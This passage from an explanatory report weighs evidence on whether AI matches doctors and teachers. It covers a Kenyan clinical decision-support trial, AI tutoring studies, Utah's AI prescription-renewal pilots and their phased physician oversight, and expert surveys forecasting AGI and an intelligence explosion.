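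Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. It is unusual for an adjustment to reverse the direction of a result, but the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the AI and only 24 saw one without. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

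The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its organisers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that checks notes. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the officer does, so even excellent advice can prevent few failures.

That also makes parity hard to prove in primary care. Suppose a trial compared clinical officers with an AI working alone, both had a failure rate of 2%, and the organisers would accept a rate of up to 2.5% from the AI. For 80% power, they would need about 12,300 patients in each group, or about 18,400 after allowing for the clustering that Agweyu and colleagues expected. The whole trial would then be almost four times the size of the Kenyan one.

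The officers' notes clearly improved with the AI. Expert reviewers had about 1.7 times the odds of giving a better rating to the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The first study found the same kinds of improvement. In this trial they did not clearly improve patients' health, though a longer or larger trial might still detect a benefit.

Officers often didn't make full use of the advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised a red alert, and judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. The officers followed the advice completely in 20% and ignored it in 23%. The reviewers thought that how far the officer followed the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Despite their extensive medical training, the officers had the same trouble using an AI's suggestions as Bean's participants,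 who had no such training.

AI Consult cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so the tool may pay for itself if it is cheap to install and maintain. The researchers found no sign that it harmed anyone, but they warn that they set no non-inferiority margin and had too few patients to detect rare harms. Evidence on patients' health is thin elsewhere too. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes the effects of such tools on patient outcomes as uncertain.

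### Replacing, assisting and the parity each study supports

The best evidence for outcome parity comes from MASAI and the insulin trial, which each tested a narrow system on one repetitive task. The LLM studies covered a much wider range of problems, but none compared the health of patients treated by an AI alone with that of patients treated by a clinician, and none tested role parity. Letting an AI prescribe by itself would come closer to testing role parity, but so far the evidence on autonomous prescribing comes from deployed systems.

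| Study | Did AI replace or assist a clinician? | Comparator | Outcome | Strongest parity supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Neither; it advised the public | People using search or their own knowledge | Conditions named and level of care chosen | None |
| Breda and colleagues | Neither; it interviewed app users for research | Clinicians reading the same chats | Match with the diagnosis users reported | Case parity, for diagnosis from a transcript |
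| AMIE clinic study (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues) | Assisted, with a physician watching | The patients' own clinicians | Blinded ratings of diagnoses and plans | Suggestive of case parity for diagnosis, but not for practical planning |
| MASAI | Replaced the second radiologist for most scans and assisted the first | Two radiologists | Cancers found and missed | Outcome parity, for one radiologist with AI |
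| Nayak and colleagues | Replaced some of the contact with a clinic | Usual care | Time to the best insulin dose | Outcome parity with usual care, on one task |
| Penda's first study (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*) | Assisted | Clinical officers without AI | Errors found in records | None for AI alone |
| Penda's randomised trial (Agweyu and colleagues) | Assisted | Clinical officers without AI | Treatment failure within 14 days | None for AI alone |

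## What deployed systems show and what the law lets them do alone

A trial with 10,000 patients has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations. A chatbot with 40 million daily users would produce that failure about 400 times a day. Real use also includes people trials tend to leave out, and it continues long after the novelty wears off.

However, people mostly decide how much to use a product, so heavy users may do better for reasons unrelated to it. Failures also go uncounted unless somebody follows up, and a company may have little reason to.

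### Goblins and the five-percent problem

Goblins is a maths practice website that about 6,000 middle school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, could use in 2025–26. Teachers assigned the problems, and an AI tutor gave step-by-step help by text, voice or virtual whiteboard. Barshay reports that pupils who solved at least two problems a week, or more than 50 over the year, scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end maths test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all.

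A modest difference between the pupils could produce that gap even if Goblins taught nobody anything. About half of the pupils reached two problems a week. If usage and scores follow bell curves, that half averages about 1.6 SD more usage than the other half, so a correlation of 0.07 between usage and scores would create a gap of 0.11 SD. A trait such as diligence would be enough if it still had a correlation of 0.26 with both usage and scores after the researchers had matched pupils on everything they could measure.

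The bias could also run the other way, because the district's teachers were encouraged to use Goblins with struggling pupils, who might have scored lower for reasons the matching didn't capture. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the study, hopes to fund a randomised trial. If Goblins raises regular users' scores by 0.11 SD, and only half the pupils offered it become regular users, the average gain among those offered it is 0.055 SD. Detecting that with 80% power takes about 2,600 pupils per group if earlier scores explain half the variation, so Deer Valley had roughly enough pupils for such a trial.

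The company advertises much larger gains than the study found. Goblins' *For district leaders wanting higher math scores* promises nearly two grade levels of growth in a year from 20 to 30 minutes of practice a week, and cites a 6,000-student study. Accelerate itself converted the gain to three extra months, or about a year and a quarter of growth in total. The company may have used another measure or a smaller group of pupils, but only 6% of pupils in Deer Valley used Goblins for at least half an hour a week.

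That 6% is typical of education software. Researchers call this the five-percent problem because only about 5% of pupils use a product as recommended, though it may work well for those who do. The rest either don't log in at home or sit idly through the screen time their school schedules. A program that raised scores by 0.3 SD for 5% of pupils and did nothing for the others would raise the school's average by 0.015 SD, which is too little to notice.

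Half the pupils managed two problems a week on Goblins, so whether it escaped the problem of low use depends on how much use counts as enough. It still did far better than the AI reading tutor that two in five children never opened. Jing Liu, who led the study, suspects that pupils liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher, in any of eight languages. Teachers also chose the problems, which probably gave them a reason to notice who hadn't done them. By contrast, in a two-year Tennessee study listed on EdWorkingPapers, pupils largely stopped using the Khanmigo tutor when it withheld answers.

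### How much of the tutoring people do

A research brief from Stanford's SCALE Initiative and the National Student Support Accelerator sorts tutoring by how much of it humans do. Langreo (2026), in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, summarises the evidence for each kind:

| Who does the tutoring | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A human tutor alone | Robust evidence that it can be highly effective |
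| A human tutor, with AI help behind the scenes | Early, but perhaps as good as a human alone or better |
| AI, with a human overseeing and stepping in | Early; results depend on how schools run it |
| AI alone | Very little research |

According to the brief, human oversight of an AI tutor improves engagement but not achievement, and the best results so far come from AI tools for human tutors.

The table mainly reflects how much research exists on each kind, not how well each works. Research on human tutoring began several decades earlier. The brief's main evidence on AI alone is that many pupils never used the product, which doesn't show how well the AI taught.

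Chris Agnew, who directs Stanford's AI Hub for Education, thinks relationships keep pupils attending long enough to benefit. Matthew Kraft of Brown University agrees that they can help, but points out that structured practice software has had promising results without them when schools organise its use well. If Kraft is right, an AI tutor could match a human tutor's results in a school where an adult makes sure the pupils turn up. That would be outcome parity for the tutoring, but not for the tutor's whole job.

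### Health questions put to chatbots

Patients use AI by choice, without a school timetable requiring it. KFF, an American health research organisation, found in a 2024 poll that about one in six adults consulted a chatbot about health at least once a month. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT health questions. No medical board licenses these conversations, because the companies present the answers as information rather than medical care.

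Most evidence of harm comes from individual cases. In 2025 doctors described a 60-year-old man who had consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. Several families have sued OpenAI over suicides that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has denied responsibility in the best-known of these lawsuits.

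The evidence of benefit is similar. In 2023 an American mother whose son had seen 17 doctors about his pain typed the notes from his scan into ChatGPT, which suggested a tethered spinal cord. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis.

These cases show that chatbots can do serious harm and real good, but not which is more common. Someone having a heart attack may stay home because a chatbot reassured her, or get to hospital in time because it urged her to go, and in either case she may never tell anyone about the conversation. Researchers could learn much more from the millions of conversations if they could link a random sample, with the users' consent, to later medical records. Without that, Bean and colleagues' trial is better evidence about the average user, and it found no benefit over searching the web.

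### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness if untreated. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both of the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year.

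The safeguards are mostly limits on the task. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and the software rejects photographs too poor to read. It doesn't choose a treatment or look for other eye diseases. The company accepts liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance, so a family doctor who can't read retinal images isn't held responsible for the diagnosis.

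The evidence came from a trial by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) with 900 patients at ten primary care sites. A specialist reading centre provided the reference standard, using more detailed images than the software had. The software caught 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others, above the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 have more than mild disease, the software would miss about 26 and send about 74 to a specialist unnecessarily.

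No doctors took the same test, so the trial didn't establish parity with them. The software may still do more good than a specialist would. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an immediate AI eye exam or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an eye exam, compared with 22% in the second. If the software catches 87% of cases in young people too, it would find about four times as much disease as a specialist who misses nothing but sees only 22% of patients.

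Permission to use a system also doesn't mean anyone will pay for it. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, proposed a separate payment category for software that performs medical services. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the category would include AI that reads retinal images. The law firm warns that paying per use could drive up spending, because each extra test costs the software company almost nothing.

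### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's experiment with the company Doctronic is closer to a doctor's work, because its AI has to question patients and decide whether they should stay on a drug. Utah law lets a state office waive rules temporarily for companies testing AI. The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A renewal works like this:

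1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and overdue blood tests.
4. If everything fits the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor.

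The list has about 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

Doctors' supervision of Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot is supposed to shrink in three phases. Doctors first approve every renewal for 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy, and in the third phase they check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. Seven months in, the pilot was still in the first phase, so doctors had approved every renewal, although Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described it as working without physician involvement.

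Under the agreement, each renewal names a prescriber, and the state will not discipline that person for relying on the AI. Anyone the AI harms can still sue Doctronic, whose malpractice insurance, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician.

Utah asked for little evidence before the launch. Doctronic offered its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan in 99.2%. The study did not test renewals, which depend on noticing what has changed since the last prescription. In Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the physician Eric Bressman argues that the state should have demanded data on renewals first. Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", a claim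 that no data from the company could support.

The first results are decent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions to escalate a case and thought the other 31% were overly cautious.

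The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because a second opinion could only raise the figure. Apparently nobody sent the approved renewals to a second doctor, who might have objected. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. If the 69% applies to every case the AI didn't renew, the AI and the first doctor agreed on about 85% of requests. Two doctors might agree no more often than that, but the published results don't include that comparison.

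The pilot is also too small to show that the AI is safe. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, counts the review of the first 250 patients among the pilot's meaningful safeguards. But 250 patients is little more than one for each drug on the list. Even if none of them was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2%. (Becker's gives the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be much better, but the agreement specifies patients.) After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

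Doctors on Utah's medical licensing board wanted the pilot stopped, and the board complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Its head, the family physician Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months, and that blood thinners on the list become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state refused to suspend the pilot. Officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that it was already safe because a doctor reviewed every decision. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what would happen when the reviews stopped.

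Much of this dispute is about what the AI should be compared with. Smith had in mind a doctor who sees the patient and asks what has changed. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) likewise judged the AI's lack of access to health records against the information clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. An AI that asks eight sets of questions may well be safer than a doctor who clicks "approve" between appointments, but less safe than one who examines the patient.

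### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has since approved several more pilots:

| Company | What the AI does | Human checks at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nolla Health | Scores acne from photographs and writes first prescriptions for creams and gels | Doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out |
| August AI | Renews about 148 drugs for long-term conditions | Prescribers review renewals before patients get them |
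| Expect Fitness | Assigns diagnosis codes and drafts pelvic-floor exercise plans | Physical therapists review the plans |
| Legion Health | Renews common psychiatric drugs at the same dose | A clinician checks the first 250 requests |

Nolla's pilot goes furthest, because the AI chooses a drug that no doctor has prescribed for the patient before. It can choose among only eight skin medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300. *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legion planned to start by the end of 2026.

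The newer agreements are stricter about evidence. Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure in each phase but sets no pass mark. Before supervision decreases, Nolla's AI must agree with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and catch every patient who should not have the drug. The state has also recruited outside evaluators, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. A doctor chosen by the licensing board will oversee Nolla's reviews.

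A perfect record on 100 patients is still easy to get by luck. If 10 of them should not have the drug, an AI that misses one such patient in ten has a 35% chance of catching all 10. That risk is probably acceptable for acne cream, but it would not be for blood thinners.

According to Holland & Knight, the October agreements with Nolla, August AI and Expect Fitness protect the companies and their clinicians only from state enforcement. Patients can still sue, the professional standard of care is unchanged, and federal law still applies. The FDA told the Associated Press that it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

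### Schools where software does most of the teaching

Alpha School, a private network that began in Austin, Texas, is the best-known school that uses software for most instruction. Pupils spend about two hours a day on academic subjects, mostly working alone with programs that choose each exercise based on the pupil's earlier answers. They spend the rest of the day on projects and workshops. Adults called guides motivate the pupils and run the workshops but don't usually teach the academic lessons.

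Alpha reports that its pupils progress about twice as fast as average on MAP, a widely used American test. No independent study seems to have checked this by comparing them with similar children elsewhere. Tuition in Austin was about $40,000 a year in 2025, so most families are rich, and they chose an unusual school they thought would suit their child. The school also rewards pupils for finishing their work. It may therefore have solved the five-percent problem with adults and incentives, which would not show that the software can replace a teacher.

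Regulators have disagreed about extending the model to publicly funded schools. Arizona approved Unbound Academy, an online school based on the model, in December 2024. Pennsylvania rejected a similar application the next month and called the AI teaching model untested.

In January 2026 the British government announced a more cautious plan to develop AI tutoring tools with teachers and make them available to schools by the end of 2027, for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. The tools are meant to supplement classroom teaching. Most of these pupils have no private tutor, so an AI that is clearly worse than a human tutor could still do a lot of good if the pupils use it.

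No authority appears to have certified an AI as a teacher, or allowed one to fill a post that legally requires a certified teacher. Some schools don't need such permission. Texas doesn't require private schools to hire certified teachers, and Arizona exempts most teachers at charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. But a 2024 California law requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a qualified person.

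### What a licence would prove

Permission to work alone is some evidence of ability when a regulator has demanded proof first. For the eye test, the FDA had a trial with targets set in advance, and it could have refused permission. But the test had to beat a fixed score rather than a group of doctors. Utah gives companies permission in order to collect evidence, so a pilot there is better evidence of how much risk the state will accept than of how good the AI is. A refusal is equally weak evidence that an AI falls short, since a regulator may not have a procedure for approving one.

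Licences also exist so that someone answers for mistakes. A doctor who carelessly renews a blood thinner can lose her livelihood, but an AI has none to lose. On this view, an AI might match doctors for years and still need a licensed person to take responsibility. The eye test suggests another solution, in which the company accepts liability and buys insurance. A company arguably has more to lose than a doctor, since the same flaw could injure thousands of its patients. Insurers would have good reason to count those injuries, so their premiums might eventually help show whether AI is safer than doctors. But a company can go bankrupt, and damages can't undo a death that a quick phone call from a doctor would have prevented.

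Supporters of AI prescribing see the law mainly as a barrier. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank whose template several state bills follow, told the Associated Press that opposition stems mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping competitors out, and delay has real consequences in Utah, where all but five counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. But Doctronic has a financial interest in allowing AI to prescribe, and Smith's income has no bearing on whether his point about stomach ulcers is correct.

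Schools offer a rough test of how much the law limits AI. If licensing were the main obstacle, AI should already have replaced teachers where schools don't have to hire certified ones. Private schools in Texas have had that freedom for years, yet even Alpha pays adults to be with the children all day. This is partly because parents want adults there and children need supervision, but also because it is hard to get children to work. Changing the law would probably affect teaching much less than prescription renewals, which an AI can already handle from start to finish.

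The law delays evidence about AI working alone. Reducing supervision in stages is a sensible way to gather it, but Utah could learn far more by randomly assigning renewal requests to either the AI or clinicians following their usual process, then comparing how many patients in each group are hospitalized. Doctronic's agreement does not require this comparison.

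## Forecasts of parity and of a singularity

Hardly anyone publishes a forecast of when AI will match a family doctor or a class teacher. Forecasters usually predict when something broader will happen, such as machines becoming able to do every task, and leave readers to work out what that implies for clinics and schools. Their middle dates range from 2028 to 2098 because they are predicting such different events.

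### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first survey, which had 352 respondents. Most gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

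Each respondent supplies three points, for example the years by which they give the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's points, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

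The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth round of the survey. AI Impacts published that round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, when the answers were nearly two years old.

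Both events include all of teaching and medicine, including surgery and playground duty. Someone who expects machines to do every task by 2042 must therefore expect role parity with teachers and doctors by then, and possibly long before. The one exception is anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, which AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore. Breaking bad news to someone might fall under that exception.

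The closest thing to a forecast for doctors is the 2016 survey's date of 2053 for surgeons. Surgeons need dexterity as well as judgement, so the same respondents would probably have given an earlier date for psychiatrists. The survey had no equivalent question about teachers.

Respondents expected AI to take over the work of surgeons decades before that of AI researchers. Grace and colleagues grouped the answers by where respondents had taken their first degree, and the groups' forecasts ranged from 31 to 46 years for surgeons and from 80 to 124 years for AI researchers. If these forecasts are right, and a singularity requires automated AI research, then AI would match doctors well before a singularity.

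But other respondents in the same survey expected machines to do every task, including AI research, within 45 years. The two sets of answers can't both be right. People may also overrate the difficulty of their own work. In 2023 AI Impacts asked which existing job would be among the last that machines could take over, and respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers). Healthcare practitioners came third, with 56, and teaching wasn't in the top five.

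### How much the wording matters

In the latest survey, the forecasts for AI doing "every task" and "every occupation" were 56 years apart. The gap should be close to zero, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether respondents imagine people building AI that does everything better than they can and then leaving it mostly unused for generations.

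Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap either. They suggest, among other things, that the occupations question follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and that thinking about particular jobs may push people towards later dates. If so, the 2042 date is earlier partly because respondents weren't picturing particular jobs, such as those in a nursery class or a hospital ward.

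A smaller change of wording also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asks half of the respondents for the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence will reach 50%, and the other half for the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 or 40 years. Both versions are ways of estimating the same thing, the probability of arrival over time. In 2023 the first group's answers put arrival 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date is an average of the two, and nobody knows which version is more accurate.

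AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the 2023 survey's answers about tasks and occupations. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range summarizes the surveyed researchers' beliefs better than any single year.

Readers can also misread a well-worded question. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, including new cures for cancer and AI that outcompetes any software engineer. A commenter objected that this summary was wrong. The question had asked what percentage of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and be mistaken would also answer 23%.

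The choice of respondents may also matter, though the likely biases point in different directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the latest AI Impacts survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Only 10% of the people invited to take part replied.

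### Bill Gates and Metaculus on parity

Bill Gates predicted on *The Tonight Show* in February 2025 that "great medical advice, great tutoring" would become free and commonplace within a decade, or by about 2035. He didn't say which doctors or tutors the AI would have to match. Advice and tutoring are only parts of what doctors and teachers do, so his prediction could come true without role parity. It also requires wide adoption, so it could fail even if AI reached outcome parity next year.

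His earlier record on this subject is mixed. In April 2023 he told an education conference that AI would be helping children learn to read and write within 18 months. The products arrived, but many of the children in Robinson and colleagues' trials never opened theirs.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a similar-sounding question by the user Anthony, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* By autumn 2024, 1,386 people had answered it. Their median forecast was 97.5% and their mean 83.2%, so a minority must have been very sceptical.

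In the test, three expert interviewers spend two hours putting exam questions to a machine and to three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science from leading universities. The interviewers choose questions that should favour the students, and everyone can use the internet. The machine passes if it outscores at least two of the three students.

Parity here means matching students on tests in three technical subjects. A current model might well pass if someone ran the exam, but it would still be unclear whether it could calm a restless class. The 97.5% is therefore almost no evidence about parity with teachers or doctors, despite the word "parity" in the title.

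### When forecasters expect general AI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at predicting events. In April and May 2026 it asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a system has to meet these conditions:

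- It is commercially available.
- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

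It is easy to quote 2050 and forget the condition. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. To get an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, which happens around 2057 if the forecast rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. (This treats the medians as if they came from one person, so it is only approximate.)

An AGI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation would outperform most psychiatrists, radiologists and university lecturers at most of their work. To be consistent, a forecaster who expects this kind of AGI in 2050 must expect AI to match them at that work by then. AI should match the average psychiatrist even earlier, because that is a lower standard than the 90th percentile.

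However, the definition leaves out surgery and probably the teaching of small children. An AI could also meet it while failing at a tenth of the tasks in each job, which in a school could include noticing possible signs of abuse, such as a child starting to flinch.

Role parity could come decades after an AI can do most of a doctor's work. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent saw an even chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and 99% of them within 50 years.

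Metaculus users expect general AI much sooner than the panel, but they are predicting easier events. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes the site's two main questions. The easier one requires an AI to pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires it to answer questions on any subject at expert level, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a physical model. Both also require it to pass a Turing test. In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for the easier one and October 2032 for the harder one.

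Neither question requires the AI to teach or treat anybody, so an AI could meet the criteria for both and still be a poor doctor. The 2032 date is much closer to Kurzweil's 2029 than to the panel's 2050, but it doesn't show that Metaculus users expect AI to match doctors 18 years earlier than the panel does.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. A small online poll is weak evidence of what the field believes. A system could also meet this definition without matching a doctor, since a well-educated person isn't necessarily qualified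 to prescribe medicine.

### When forecasters expect AI progress to accelerate

The AI Impacts surveys are unusual in asking about both parity and a singularity. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, then estimate the chance that it will dramatically speed up global technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty.

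A tenfold speed-up is a reasonable stand-in for a singularity, so these answers give a rough estimate of the wait between machines being able to do every task and a singularity. If the wait follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its median is √(2 × 30) ≈ 7.7 years, and the chance that it lasts more than five years is about 61%. Parity with teachers and doctors can't come after machines can do every task, so the gap between parity and the speed-up would be at least as long as this wait.

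This is some of the better survey evidence that parity will come well before a singularity, but the question assumes that order. It asks how soon a speed-up will follow once machines can do everything, so respondents cannot answer that AI will speed up AI research first, while it is still bad at other jobs.

Respondents were also unsure whether there would be an intelligence explosion. AI Impacts asked them about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of 299 people, 29% thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely. The medians for all these questions have barely changed since 2016.

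*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 also expected a delay between human-level AI and superintelligence. They expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines could do most human professions as well as a typical person.

When asked separately about AGI and about AI that can improve itself with little human involvement, researchers in the Cybernews poll gave nearly the same timelines. Slightly more of them said that self-improving AI already existed (26.2%) than said so of AGI. Adding those who expected each within two years gives 47.6% for self-improving AI and 46.6% for AGI, a difference of one person. These researchers evidently don't expect decades to pass between the two, though an AI that improves itself a little wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion.

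People closer to AI development give early dates for automating AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) repeats the company's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and claims that the company has already met an earlier target for an automated "research intern". A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because companies set targets partly to motivate staff and impress investors.

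More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, are more cautious in a paper published in September 2026. According to Exame, they write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

Such extrapolations usually rely on the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human takes, that it can complete at a given success rate. In May 2026, METR's figure for the best model was 3 hours and 6 minutes at an 80% success rate. AI Futures, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

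A three-month project takes about 500 working hours, which is a little over seven doublings from three hours. At AI Futures' rate, AI would reach that length between late 2028 and early 2029. If the doubling time went back to the seven months that METR originally estimated, it would take until the second half of 2030. If software tasks are a poor guide to research, the calculation may be of little use.

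*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. They disagreed about when AI could improve itself and whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

### How good the forecasters have been

When Alexander checked the 2016 AI Impacts survey in 2023, the respondents looked impressively accurate. Of the milestones he could judge, they had been too early on six and too late on six. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which was when he judged that it had happened. (Grace and colleagues' own paper gives 2026 for essays, because it combines the answers differently, so even this success depends on the method.)

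The 2022 respondents did much worse. AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than they expected and none later. Respondents predicted that a program would beat champion poker players in 2027, but one had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey, and Alexander's judges thought it passed five more milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

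Alexander suspects that respondents mostly give the number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, regardless of the year they are asked. If so, "six years away" might be accurate in 2016 and badly wrong in 2022. In the six years between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about halfway between staying fixed and staying the same number of years away.

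The respondents were also bad at predicting the order of events. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order of milestones at only 0.1 to 0.2. They expected AI to beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* before it reached any other milestone, but it still hadn't done so when he wrote. This is a more serious weakness than being a few years off on every date, because the claim that parity will come before a singularity is about order.

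Newer forecasts have also underestimated progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Eighteen days after the survey opened, and before it closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That increase was about 84% of the rise experts had expected over more than eight months. Experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected this in 2028. On AI Futures' estimate of the trend, it would happen around November 2026.

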